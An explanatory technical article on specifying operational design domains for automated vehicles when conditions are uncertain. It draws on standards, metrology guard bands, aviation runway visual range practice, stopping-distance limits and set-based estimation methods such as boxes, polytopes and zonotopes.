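# Specifying operating conditions that are only partially known or measurable

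## What is being specified, and what can be unknown about it?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to operate. The ODD of a motorway driving feature might include divided roads, daylight and light rain, and exclude snow, junctions and pedestrians. The term comes from the car industry. Aviation has adopted it, and researchers have applied it or similar concepts to rail, shipping and farming. Developers use the ODD to decide what to test, and regulators use it to decide what they are approving. UN vehicle regulations also rely on it. A running system should hand over control or stop when it leaves its ODD.

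Stopping at the right moment is hard when operating conditions are only partly known. A specification may clearly require 200 m of visibility, but the car's sensor may measure visibility with an unknown error. Other conditions have no sensor, and some are missing from the specification.

### The ODD as a subset

The standard definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a document of the engineering society SAE International. J3016 defines an ODD as the conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

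Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that J3016 has no definition of "operating condition" or "restriction", and no account of how the ODD relates to the world around it. Shakeri's repair starts with that world. The operational domain (OD) is all the conditions that the system could meet, inside its ODD or outside. An attribute is one describable condition: road type, presence of pedestrians, speed, visibility. Each attribute Aᵢ has a set Dᵢ of possible values, and the operational domain is every combination of them:

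OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

A specification is a finite collection of statements. Each one compares an attribute with a value (road type = motorway, pedestrians = false, speed < 60 km/h), and "and" and "not" join them together. The ODD is then the part of the operational domain that satisfies the specification:

ODD = { x ∈ OD : x satisfies the specification }

So the specification is a text, and the ODD is the possibly infinite set that the text defines. At any moment, the values around the car form a single point x, the current operational domain, and monitoring means checking whether that point lies in the set. Even in this small example, Shakeri's plain-language rule and formula set slightly different boundaries. The rule allows speeds up to 60 km/h, while the formula requires speeds below 60, so only the rule allows a car to travel at exactly 60.

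Other fields define the operational domain more narrowly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) adopts an aviation definition in which the operational domain specifies all *foreseeable* operating conditions, and the ODD allocates those requirements to a particular system. The broader definition also includes unforeseen conditions, which matters when asking what a specification has missed.

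*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that checks whether a situation falls within an ODD. It translates a readable ODD file and a description of the current situation into logic, then passes both to a solver, a program that searches for values that make all the formulas true at once. In the paper's parking-assistance example, the ODD requires a length of more than 12 m and a curve. It excludes a puddle or snow on the surface if the location is on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The situation file gives a length of 13 m, a curve, snow, and a location on the shoulder. The combination of snow and shoulder is excluded, so no values satisfy all the formulas and the car is outside the ODD.

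That answer is exact, given the inputs, but the file doesn't record how accurate the 13 m is. A missing value is a worse problem than an uncertain one. If the line about the surface is deleted, a solver of this kind can normally assign any surface. A dry surface makes the formulas true, so the situation passes. An unmeasured condition is therefore treated as favourable, unless the engineer also checks whether some other value would put the car outside its operating conditions.

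### Vocabularies and defaults

Writing statements about attributes requires an agreed list of them. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, provides one in three top-level groups, mainly for vehicles at levels 3 and 4 of SAE's scale, which drive themselves within limits. Scenery elements stay in one place, such as zones, drivable areas and junctions. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Each group branches into finer entries, and a developer who includes a high-level attribute includes everything beneath it. "Rainfall" therefore includes heavy rain, and a system that can handle only light rain (under 2.5 mm/h) needs the finer entry. Attributes can also depend on one another. For example, a car may be allowed to drive at 70 km/h on dry roads but only 40 km/h in rain. They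 can also carry a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. BSI (2025), the British standards body, has turned its own older taxonomy into a guide to the ISO document.

In April 2025, ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and toolmakers, released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a machine-readable data model with exchange formats (ASAM, 2025). Engineers can use it to describe an ODD, an operational domain, current conditions, or the conditions of a place where they plan to deploy. ASAM's earlier concept paper distinguished attributes, which are yes-or-no concepts such as rain, from parameters, which quantify them, such as a rainfall rate in mm/h. (Shakeri's broader use of "attribute" covers both.) The concept paper also requires that every situation, including an uncertain or fuzzy one, be classified as either inside or outside the ODD. Qualifiers for uncertainty and probability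 are optional.

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes a NATO model of vehicle mobility in which each terrain input can carry a label (measured, inferred or notional) and data on its uncertainty.

OpenODD has two defaults for conditions that a specification never mentions. The restrictive default puts them outside the ODD, and the permissive default puts them inside. A blank specification therefore allows nothing under the restrictive default and everything in the vocabulary under the permissive one. ASAM's example is a vocabulary that lists low, medium and heavy rainfall and thunderstorms, but not cloud bursts.

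| Status of "cloud burst" | Restrictive default | Permissive default |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the vocabulary | Outside | Outside |
| Added to the vocabulary later, still unmentioned in the specification | Outside | Inside |

The second row is a concern for anyone who uses the permissive default, because someone who has never seen the car could expand the conditions in which it may drive by editing a shared dictionary.

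ASAM recommends the restrictive default for the specification as a whole. Following a British scenario-catalogue project, it argues that a system can hardly have been "specifically designed" for something its designers did not foresee. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) also choose this default in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, and add that templates with default values can reproduce most of the convenience of defining by exclusion. That convenience is the main argument for the permissive default, since an ODD that covers nearly all roads is tedious to build up entry by entry. But the permissive default also makes it easy to include conditions by mistake. A specification that doesn't mention lane width, for example, admits every width in the vocabulary, including 1.5 m, which is too narrow for most ordinary-sized cars.

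The restrictive default achieves less than it seems to. Under ISO 34503, naming a zone includes everything inside it unless the developer explicitly excludes it, so the rule within a single entry is permissive. A default also determines only whether smoke falls within the specified operating conditions, and the car still needs a way to detect it.

ISO 34503 excludes the monitoring requirements for ODD attributes from its scope, but it explains why monitoring is essential. The system has to compare current conditions with the ODD to decide whether to start a stopping manoeuvre or ask a person to take over, and it has to forecast an approaching boundary early enough to act. Developers must define attributes so that the system can detect whether it is still inside the ODD, and must provide an objective measurement for each. The standard leaves others to decide how accurate the comparison has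 to be and what to do with a doubtful reading.

### A car that needs 200 m

Take a car feature that its manufacturer allows only where visibility is 200 m or more. The feature is invented, and its round numbers keep the arithmetic easy. The car estimates visibility with a sensor whose error has two parts. The offset is a fixed but unknown bias: this particular sensor reads up to 10 m too high or too low, and goes on doing so. The random error changes from reading to reading, by up to 20 m either way. In symbols:

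reading = true visibility + offset + random error

A single reading can therefore be wrong by up to 30 m, so a reading of 200 m fits any true visibility from 170 to 230 m. If the fog is steady and the random errors average out to zero, a thousand readings with a mean of 200 m narrow that range to roughly 190 to 210 m. Another thousand would hardly narrow it further, because the offset is the same in every reading.

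Some methods need a probability distribution instead of hard bounds. For those, we assume the whole error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 15 m. This describes a slightly different sensor, because about one reading in 22 is off by more than 30 m (two standard deviations), which the hard bounds rule out.

### Five kinds of ignorance

A noisy or biased reading, like that of the visibility sensor, is the most familiar kind of ignorance and probably the easiest to deal with, because a laboratory can test the sensor and measure its error. But Shakeri leaves open how ODD monitoring should handle measurement error, including basic questions such as whether the system should treat an object on the road as a point or give it a radius.

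A car cannot observe tyre grip in advance. How hard it can brake depends on a stretch of road its tyres have not yet touched, and it measures the grip there by braking or steering, which uses some of that grip. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski et al., 2020) notes that a vehicle may need identification manoeuvres, small movements made to take measurements, to fill in the parameters of its model of its own dynamics. A car can make these manoeuvres on an empty straight, but they are risky in a bend with traffic behind it.

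An unannounced road closure is a case of missing context. The vocabulary covers the closure (ISO lists mobile work zones and temporary road structures), and a camera can see the barriers once they are near. But the crew that put up the barriers knew about them an hour ago, and they are not on the car's map. A better camera would detect them only a few hundred metres sooner, while a message from the road operator would inform the car before it set out.

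Some attributes are missing from the specification altogether. In Shakeri's smoke example, the vehicle may also have no smoke detector. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) assumes that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation, and the standards bodies agree. ASAM accepts completeness relative to a vocabulary, meaning that every listed attribute is classified as inside or outside the ODD, while the list itself stays open. ISO expects that no practical ODD will cover everything in the place of deployment, and concludes that the system needs fallback manoeuvres.

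The hardest limit to specify is the point at which the system itself stops performing adequately. Experts usually write the ODD early in development, when there may be no finished system to test. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ranges of some individual parameters are fairly evident, but that their interactions are almost impossible to define beforehand when factors such as weather are involved. An aircraft's landing speed, for instance, depends on weather and visibility together. The paper instead derives the ODD from recorded data. Each recorded operating point contributes to the membership scores of nearby conditions. These contributions combine into a score between 0 and 1 for each condition, which counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The shape of the boundary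 is then based on evidence rather than a guess, but someone still has to decide which recorded points belong inside, and a mistake in that decision makes the boundary wrong too.

Machine learning makes the performance limit harder to find. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use learned models because they cannot fully specify the operational domain. The limits of such a model depend on its training data, and inputs unlike that data (out-of-distribution inputs) can occur well within the visibility and speed limits specified for the vehicle.

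### True, written and measured limits

Much confusion about "the ODD limit" comes from using the phrase for three different boundaries. The true performance limit is the visibility below which the feature is no longer safe. The written limit is the number in the specification, 200 m. The measured limit is the true visibility at which the sensor's reading crosses 200 m, which in the example varies between 170 and 230 m.

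Published definitions of the ODD differ in which boundary they use. J3016 defines it by the conditions engineers designed for, which is the written limit. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* defines it by the conditions under which using the learned components does not endanger the system, which is the true limit. The paper then trains a monitor to predict exits from the ODD using whatever observations are available.

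Suppose that the true visibility is 185 m and the sensor reads 205 m. The car has left its ODD, but the monitor has not detected this. Whether anyone is in danger depends on the minimum visibility the feature needs to operate safely, which neither the reading nor the specification gives. If the feature works down to 160 m, the car is outside the manufacturer's limit but still safe. Now suppose the feature cannot reliably detect an unlit trailer when visibility is below 220 m. At a true visibility of 210 m, with a perfect sensor, the monitor correctly reports that the car is inside its ODD, but the car is unsafe. Fixing this requires raising the written limit or improving the feature, since a better visibility sensor would not help.

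The usual performance measures for monitors do not cover this second case. ASAM proposes recording how often a system reports "inside" when it is outside, how often it does the reverse, and how long it takes to detect that it has left. All three compare the measured limit with the written one, so a monitor could score perfectly on them even if 200 m was the wrong limit to write.

### Is the boundary itself uncertain?

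Nolte and colleagues argue that ODD boundaries are inherently uncertain, regardless of what sensors can measure. Public traffic is an open world, where almost anything can happen at any time. Writing an ODD and listing the objects and events that the vehicle must handle is an attempt to turn that open world into a closed one by making assumptions. Those assumptions may be false, so the boundary is uncertain too. The problem grows with the size of the ODD, because a larger one multiplies the possible scenarios until specification and testing are both likely to be incomplete. The only exception they suggest is that a design might avoid the problem by being so cautious that the car would be of little use as transport.

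A manufacturer can specify an exact limit, such as 200 m, and ASAM requires one. The argument therefore works better as a claim about how far that limit can be relied on. The 200 m figure rests on an assumption, for example that nothing in the fog will be harder to see than the objects the engineers tested with, and that assumption may be wrong. The argument is conceptual and its illustration is a constructed scene at a junction, so it gives reason to believe in the uncertainty but doesn't show how large it is or how often such assumptions fail.

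Nolte and colleagues also think that a vehicle with so much redundancy that no single failure affects its driving would still need this kind of monitoring. Spare components protect against component failures, but the ODD rests on assumptions about the surroundings, and a car with no faults can still drive into fog. They conclude that the vehicle must be able to assess how close it is to its limits and how likely it is to cross them. A check that returns only "inside" or "outside" doesn't provide this information.

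## What does a numerical limit mean when the sensor is inexact?

The simplest way to write a measurable condition is as an interval, such as visibility of at least 200 m or rain below 2.5 mm/h. The interval refers to the actual visibility or rainfall, but the car has only a sensor reading. A specification that gives the number 200 is therefore incomplete unless it also states which readings are good enough.

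### One interval for each attribute

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, specify the conditions for an automated valet parking system, which drives a car from a drop-off area to a free space. Their boundaries divide each attribute into bands:

| Attribute | Bands |
|---|---|
| Rain, mm/h | Light: under 2.5. Moderate: 2.5 to 7.7. Heavy: 7.7 or more |
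| Fog, as visibility in m | Severity 1: 1,610 or more. Severity 2: 805 to 1,610. Severity 3: 244 to 805. Severity 4: 60 to 244. Severity 5: under 60 |
| Surrounding light, lux | Sunlight: 107.527 or more. Very dark day: 10.8 to 107.527. Twilight: 0.0011 to 10.8. Starlight: 0.0001 to 0.0011. Overcast night: under 0.0001 |

Each of these bands includes its lower end and excludes its upper end, so every true value belongs to exactly one band. (The paper's speed bands overlap at 60 km/h, which is both "medium" and "high".) The figure of 107.527 lux matches 10 foot-candles, an older unit of light, converted with a rounded factor, so its decimals don't mean that the limit is known that precisely.

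The paper's formal definition gives each attribute one concrete value at each time and place, so it doesn't account for sensor error. Suppose the car has the sensor from the visibility example, which can be wrong by up to 30 m. A reading of 230 m then means the true visibility is between 200 and 260 m, so the fog could be severity 3 or severity 4. Only a reading below 30 m would guarantee severity 5. The check now has to compare a range of possible visibilities, rather than a single value, with the range for each severity level. The range of possible values can widen further when the car uses the reading in a calculation, such as working out a safe speed.

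### Tolerance, acceptance and the gap between them

Factory inspectors have the same problem when they measure a part that is close to the limit of its permitted size. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) also known as JCGM 106, sets out the standard answer, which is to separate two intervals. The tolerance interval contains the permissible true values, which for the car are 200 m and above. The acceptance interval contains the readings that count as a pass, for example 230 m and above. The gap between the two limits, here 30 m, is called the guard band.

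An inspector can mistakenly accept a bad item or reject a good one. The risk of the first mistake is called the consumer's risk, because the buyer often bears the cost, and the risk of the second is called the producer's risk. For a car that is already driving, the first mistake is failing to detect that it has left its operating conditions, and the second is a false alarm.

The most basic rule has no guard band and accepts any reading inside the tolerance interval. Near the limit, this is a coin toss. If the reading is exactly 200 m and errors in both directions are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the true visibility is below 200 m. With normally distributed error, the chance that the limit really holds is

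P(true visibility ≥ limit) = Φ((reading − limit) / u)

Here u is the standard deviation of the error (15 m in the example), and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A reading of 215 m gives 84%, and 230 m gives 97.7%. Metrologists often choose a guard band of 2u because it keeps the chance of a wrong acceptance at or below 2.3%, a maximum reached only when the reading is exactly on the acceptance limit.

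The 2.3% risk applies only when we know very little about the visibility before taking the reading. Suppose a good forecast puts visibility on this road at about 150 m, with a standard deviation of 30 m. A reading of 230 m is now more likely to be too high. Combining the forecast and the reading by Bayes' theorem gives a best estimate of 214 m and a 15% chance that the true value is below 200 m, more than six times the earlier risk with the same sensor and guard band.

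A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. OIML gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%, used where the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only at readings of about 107 km/h or more. This margin protects the driver from a false accusation. The equivalent for the car would be to keep driving until a reading below 170 m showed that it had left its ODD. This rule would treat inconclusive readings as inside the ODD, whereas the earlier one treats them as outside. A specification therefore needs to state which side of the limit the guard band is on, as well as its width.

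### The 200 m limit in numbers

With errors of at most 30 m in either direction, the possible readings fall into three groups:

- A reading of 230 m or more proves that visibility is at least 200 m.
- A reading below 170 m proves that it is not.
- Any reading from 170 m up to 230 m leaves the question undecided.

These verdicts are certain as long as the 30 m bound holds, but they don't show how often the car will make each mistake. We need the normal model for that. The table gives the chance that a single reading passes a check at 200 m and the chance that it passes one at 230 m.

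| True visibility | Should it pass? | Passes at 200 m | Passes at 230 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 m | No | 16% | 0.1% |
| 195 m | No | 37% | 1% |
| 200 m | Yes, just | 50% | 2% |
| 220 m | Yes | 91% | 25% |
| 250 m | Yes | Almost 100% | 91% |

The guard band cuts wrong acceptances at a true 195 m from 37% to 1%, but it raises wrong rejections at a true 220 m from 9% to 75%. It moves the whole acceptance curve 30 m to the right without making the sensor any better at telling 195 m from 220 m, so 250 m is accepted exactly as often under the stricter check as 220 m is under the looser one. OIML notes that, in general, reducing one risk with a given instrument increases the other. Where to set the acceptance limit therefore depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

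How often the mistakes happen also depends on how often the car is near the limit. OIML illustrates this with a resistor factory in which 90 of every 100 resistors meet the specification. The inspectors use a narrow guard band, half a standard deviation wide. They wrongly accept one of the 10 bad resistors and wrongly reject seven of the 90 good ones. About 99% of the resistors they accept are good, but so are 44% of those they reject. For a car, the weather determines how often visibility is near the limit. In a dry region where visibility hardly ever falls near 200 m, even a wide guard band will cause few false alarms.

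### Why averaging helps with only half of the error

A car can narrow the guard band by averaging many readings, but even in steady fog this reduces only the random error, not the offset. If the random errors in n readings are independent and each has a standard deviation σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With σ = 10 m, averaging 100 readings reduces this to 1 m. The car could then use an acceptance limit of about 212 m, which is the 200 m limit plus 10 m for the largest possible offset and 2 m for the remaining random error.

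That calculation relies on the random errors being independent, which makes them cancel. If we know only that each error is at most 20 m, all 100 could be 20 m too high, and the mean would be too. Readings taken a fraction of a second apart may not be independent, because they share the same patch of fog or the same drop of water on the lens. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the mean never falls below half that of a single reading, however many readings the car takes.

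Averaging can even make a biased sensor worse. Suppose two cars of the same model are driving where the true visibility is 195 m. One sensor has an offset of +10 m, the other −10 m, and both have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 m. With single readings and a plain check for at least 200 m, the first car passes 69% of the time and the second 7%. If they average 100 readings, the first passes practically every time and the second practically never. The manufacturer's figures for the whole fleet might look acceptable, even though the same cars drive into fog that is too thick every time.

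Averages also lag behind changing weather. If visibility is falling by 60 m a minute, a one-minute average is 30 m higher than the current value, which uses up the whole guard band.

### How accurate are real visibility instruments?

The 30 m in the example is invented, but it is a reasonable size for an error. ICAO's *Manual of Runway Visual Range Observing and Reporting Practices* (2005), from the UN's civil aviation agency, describes the two instruments that airports use. A transmissometer sends a beam of light to a receiver, typically 30 to 75 m away, and measures how much arrives. A forward-scatter meter has a transmitter and receiver about a metre apart. It measures the small amount of light that droplets deflect from the beam, and estimates from this how much light the air removes. The forward-scatter meter is closer in size to something a car could carry, but its accuracy varies with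 the weather:

| Source of error in a forward-scatter meter | Size | Effect at a true 200 m |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between units in fog, with tight manufacturing | ±7% | About 14 m either way |
| Differences between units in field tests, after the same calibration | Often significant, e.g. 15% | About 30 m |
| Differences between the snow and fog calibrations | Up to ±30% | Up to 60 m either way |
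| Rain | Up to a factor of two too low | A reading as low as 100 m |
| Smoke, sand or dust that absorbs light | Can read too high | Depends on the particles |
| Undetected snow on the windows | Reads too high | Depends on the blockage |

Trained staff clean and recalibrate these airport instruments, so a sensor on a dirty car would probably be less accurate. Even the airport instruments are much less accurate than pilots would like. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology lists the desirable accuracy for runway visual range as ±10 m up to 400 m, ±25 m from 400 m to 800 m, and ±10% above that. ICAO treats these figures as a goal, not a requirement.

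A single accuracy figure in a brochure is little help in choosing a guard band. ICAO points out that "±10 per cent" could be a standard deviation, a mean error or several other things, and recommends publishing the whole spread of the ratio between the instrument's readings and a reference, separately for each range of visibility and type of weather. Heyn (2018) adds that the commonly quoted "scatter measurement accuracy" reflects only how well a sensor responds to its calibration unit, and that a realistic figure normally requires field comparisons.

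The calibration unit gets its value from comparisons with a transmissometer in real fog. The Dutch weather service's network of forward-scatter sensors depends on a reference transmissometer, so Strickland and Bloemink (2025) checked a new one in *Verification of the Vaisala LT31 Transmissometer*. An error in the reference would give every sensor in the network the same offset, which averaging across the sensors would not remove.

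### Runway visual range

Aviation has for decades set numerical visibility limits using runway visual range (RVR), the distance over which a pilot on the centre line can see the runway's markings or lights. No instrument measures RVR directly. A computer calculates it from the clarity of the air, the intensity of the lights and the brightness of the background, which determines how much light the eye needs.

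The definition of visibility makes a large difference. In air where a dark object disappears at 100 m, ICAO's tables give an RVR of 247 m by day and 373 m at night for bright runway lights. The same fog would therefore meet a 200 m limit for lights but not for dark objects. A car that estimated visibility from the tail lamps ahead could satisfy its specification and still see an unlit trailer too late.

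Operating conditions can change how far a camera detects objects, which is separate from measurement error. *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, by Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri, reports a simulated camera that detected a vehicle ahead at 204.8 m in full daylight and at 135.0 m on a night without any light source. The feature under consideration needed 150 m at 130 km/h. A guard band on a fog reading would not account for this loss of range.

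Pilots normally may not begin a precision approach, one with both sideways and vertical guidance, if the reported RVR is below the minimum. ICAO gives commonly accepted minima of 550 to 1,200 m for Category I approaches, 350 m for Category II, 300 m for Category IIIA and 100 m for Category IIIB. Equipment requirements get stricter as the minimum falls. The minimum also depends on other aids, such as approach lighting. For a decision height (the height at which the pilot must see enough to land or else climb away) of 200 to 210 ft, a version of the UK CAA's *AMC5 NCC.OP.110 Aerodrome operating minima* from before 30 October 2025 requires 550 m with full approach lighting and 1,200 m with none.

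Airports build a safety margin into the reported runway visual range (RVR) instead of adding a guard band to the minimum. They deliberately bias RVR low in up to three ways. Most countries round it down to the next reporting step, and the steps are 25 m apart for values below 400 m. All countries assume that the runway lamps are dimmer than new ones. At least one country lowers the reported value immediately when conditions worsen, but waits for a rise of one and a half steps before raising it.

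Rounding down adds no safety margin, because all the minima above are themselves reporting steps. An estimate of 349 m fails a 350 m minimum with or without rounding down, and an estimate of 351 m passes either way. Rounding up would be harmful, since it would let 349 m pass. Halving the assumed lamp intensity does add a margin, because it reduces the calculated RVR by up to 13%. But ageing, dirt and an awkward viewing angle can together dim a lamp by a factor of four, which removes that margin. ICAO also warns against combining such biases, because they can close a runway that is safe to use.

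The car's limit can also count the sensor error twice. If its engineers chose 200 m because the feature needs 170 m and the sensor can be wrong by 30 m, a 230 m acceptance limit adds the 30 m margin again. To prevent this, they should state in the specification whether 200 m refers to the true visibility or to the sensor reading.

### Where guard bands fall short

OIML's method applies to a quantity with essentially one true value, such as the resistance of a resistor. In patchy fog, visibility varies along the runway. ICAO describes a case where one instrument could indicate an RVR of 2,000 m while another, 1,500 m further along, indicates 500 m. Both could be working perfectly. This is why the lowest-visibility landings normally require instruments at three places along the runway.

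A car's sensor may sample only the air next to the car. Suppose that visibility is 1,000 m in that air, but a bank of fog with 50 m visibility begins 100 m ahead. The clear stretch causes a tenth of the light loss that makes a dark object disappear, and the fog causes the rest within another 45 m. Visibility from the car is therefore 145 m, although its sensor correctly reads 1,000 m. A 30 m guard band is far too small to cover that error. There is some evidence that local readings can represent a wider area. US field studies found forward-scatter meters about as good as transmissometers at estimating conditions 150 m away, and wind carries different air past a fixed sensor. But the engineers still have to add an allowance for the distance between the sensor and the relevant stretch of road, because a laboratory test of the sensor won't reveal the error this distance causes.

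Another objection is that the error bound depends on the conditions. With a 200 m limit and a possible error of 15%, the car accepts readings from 230 m and rejects those below 170 m. If snow raises the possible error to 30%, the undecided range grows to between 140 and 260 m. A car that keeps using its fog settings in snow will then accept readings between 230 and 260 m, which don't establish that visibility is at least 200 m. It could switch to a wider guard band when it detects snow, but then the visibility check relies on a second sensor that can also be wrong. ICAO also cautions that corrections for the type of weather may be inaccurate when rain and fog, or rain and snow, occur together.

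Always using the widest bound is safe, but it makes the feature available less often. The car would refuse to drive at a reading of 240 m in ordinary fog because that reading would be inadequate in snow. Applying guard bands to several attributes also makes false refusals more likely. If visibility, rain and light are all acceptable but close to their limits, and each check has an independent 9% chance of a false rejection, the car will refuse to drive about 25% of the time. An owner whose car often refuses to drive in acceptable weather may stop using the feature or stop trusting it.

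Only a better sensor can reduce both mistakes at once. If the standard deviation of the error falls from 15 m to 7.5 m, a guard band of 15 m keeps the chance of wrongly accepting a value below the limit to at most 2.3%, as 30 m did before. The acceptance limit drops to 215 m, and the car wrongly rejects a true 220 m about 25% of the time instead of 75%. Taking more readings won't be enough if much of the error is offset, so the manufacturer may have to pay for better calibration.

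## How can limits be set when conditions interact and some are hidden?

A car has to see at least as far as its stopping distance, which depends on its speed and the road's grip. A fixed visibility limit of 200 m would therefore be a poor fit for many situations, even with a perfect visibility sensor. The car also usually can't measure grip until it brakes.

### Stopping distance as a joint limit

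When an obstacle appears, the car keeps its speed while the system reacts, and then it brakes. With speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, it covers

stopping distance = v t + v²/(2a)

Suppose the reaction time is 1 s, and the road allows a deceleration of 5 m/s² when grip is good but only 2.5 m/s² when it is poor.

| Speed | Stopping distance, good grip | Stopping distance, poor grip |
|---|---|---|
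| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 120 m | 210 m |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 87.5 m | 150 m |

A fixed limit of 200 m is unsafe at 30 m/s with poor grip. If a stationary obstacle came into view at 200 m, the car would hit it at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). At 25 m/s with good grip, the same limit is more than twice what the car needs. Raising the limit to 210 m would remove the danger but restrict the feature even more at lower speeds.

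Separate intervals cause this problem because they allow every combination of the values they contain. If a specification allows speeds up to 30 m/s, decelerations of 2.5 m/s² or more and visibility of 200 m or more, it also allows all three extremes at once. A set-based specification instead defines a region of permitted combinations. With s for visibility, the region for the car is

ODD = { (v, a, s) : v ≤ 30 and s ≥ v t + v²/(2a) }

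In Shakeri's specification language, each statement compares one attribute with a fixed value, so an engineer can't write this inequality directly. But "and" and "not" together can express "or", which is enough to approximate the curve with steps. For poor grip, the specification could require 150 m of visibility at speeds up to 25 m/s and 210 m above that. This is safe but stricter than necessary, since it would require 210 m at 26 m/s, where 161 m is enough. Steps of 1 m/s would reduce the excess to 13 m or less at these speeds. However, the number of combinations multiplies with every attribute, and ten steps in each of five attributes would give 100,000.

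Engineers can avoid the steps by defining a new attribute, the stopping margin, as visibility minus stopping distance. A single interval (margin of at least zero) then describes the whole curve. The car still needs a value for grip to calculate the margin.

### Covering every possible grip

If the engineers know only that deceleration will be between 2.5 and 5 m/s², they can require the car to be safe at every value in that range. The resulting region is called a robust set:

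{ (v, s) : v ≤ 30 and s ≥ v t + v²/(2a) for every a from 2.5 to 5 }

Stopping distance is longest when deceleration is lowest, so only the 2.5 m/s² case matters. At a true visibility of 200 m, the highest permitted speed is 29.2 m/s. A car at 30 m/s is outside the robust set but can return to it by slowing slightly. At 25 m/s, it has 50 m to spare. If the 200 m is a sensor reading that could be 30 m too high, true visibility may be only 170 m, which limits the car to 26.8 m/s.

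Slowing down works because the system can control its speed, unlike fog or grip. Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, describe a similar choice in a network of battery-powered sensors. When interference is mild, the network can deliver five packets of data per second at minimum transmission power, and its batteries last five to eight years. Heavy interference requires maximum power for the same data rate, which cuts battery life to between one and three years. The network stays within its operating conditions by changing its settings, but this shortens battery life, just as slowing down lengthens the car's journey.

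### Combining readings without probabilities

The robust set treats grip as completely unknown within its bounds, but a car collects evidence about other conditions as it drives. Set-membership estimation uses that evidence when engineers have hard bounds on the errors but no probabilities. The program keeps a set of all states consistent with the readings so far. It enlarges the set between readings to allow for possible changes, then removes the states that each new reading rules out.

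Suppose that visibility changes by at most 1 m per second and the sensor can be wrong by up to 30 m. A reading of 245 m means the true visibility is between 215 and 275 m. Ten seconds later, it could be anywhere from 205 to 285 m. The sensor now reads 205 m, which allows 175 to 235 m. Only values from 205 to 235 m fit both readings. The latest reading alone doesn't establish whether visibility meets a 200 m minimum, but the two readings together prove that it does.

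The monitor then compares the possible states with the permitted region. If all of them lie in the region, the verdict is "inside". If none do, it is "outside", and otherwise it is "undecided". For the car, with grip unknown, the three verdicts can arise as follows:

| Speed | Possible visibility | Possible stopping distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 205 to 235 m | 87.5 to 150 m | Inside |
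| 30 m/s | 205 to 235 m | 120 to 210 m | Undecided |
| 30 m/s | 50 to 110 m | 120 to 210 m | Outside |

In the undecided case, the car is unsafe only if grip is close to its minimum and visibility is below 210 m. The method doesn't estimate how likely that is, because it treats every value in the set alike.

The verdicts are only as reliable as the bounds, but the readings can sometimes show that a bound is wrong. If the next reading, after another ten seconds, is 300 m, the true visibility should be at least 270 m, but the earlier readings allow no more than 245 m. Either the sensor error exceeded 30 m or the visibility changed faster than the engineers assumed. The specification needs to state what the car should do in this case. Starting again from the newest reading is reasonable if the fog lifted suddenly, but dangerous if the sensor is faulty. Smaller violations may go unnoticed, because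 the range implied by a wrong reading can still overlap with the range the earlier readings allow.

### Boxes, polytopes and zonotopes

With many attributes, the exact set of possible states can quickly become too complicated to calculate, so programs enclose it in a simpler shape.

A box stores one interval, or two numbers, for each quantity. It is fast, but it discards the links between quantities. Suppose the visibility sensor reads 240 m and, a minute later, 190 m. If each reading can be off by up to 30 m independently, visibility could have fallen by as much as 110 m or risen by as much as 10 m. But up to 10 m of each error is the sensor's fixed offset, which cancels out when we subtract the readings. Visibility must therefore have fallen by between 10 and 90 m. A program that stores only the two intervals can't calculate this narrower range.

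A polytope has flat faces, each described by a linear inequality, so it can represent such links. It also suits the car's stopping curve. For speeds between 25 and 30 m/s with poor grip, a straight line from 150 to 210 m requires at most 1.25 m of extra visibility, compared with up to 60 m for the two-step version above. However, polytopes can take a lot of computing time, because the number of faces and corners can grow with every reading.

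The polytopes in common use are also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the shape stays inside it. They therefore can't have holes or dents, which is a problem when certain combinations in the middle of the data are unsafe. Christensen and colleagues tested this with data for the vertical part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They excluded a region and checked what share of its points each method would wrongly accept. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the remaining data, accepted 54.7%. Their own method, which builds the accepted region from scores around recorded points, accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when they also supplied the excluded points as counterexamples.

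A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of line segments, often one for each independent source of error. It contains every point reachable from the centre by moving some distance, forwards or backwards, along each segment. The sensor's offset would be a single segment that shifts both visibility readings together, so a zonotope gives the correct range of 10 to 90 m for the fall in visibility. Adding a new source of error takes little computation, because it only adds a segment. But a zonotope is always symmetrical about its centre, and the overlap of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope. After a new reading, the program has to enclose the overlap in a larger zonotope, which brings back some states that the reading had ruled out. It also has to merge segments from time to time to keep the list short, which enlarges the shape again.

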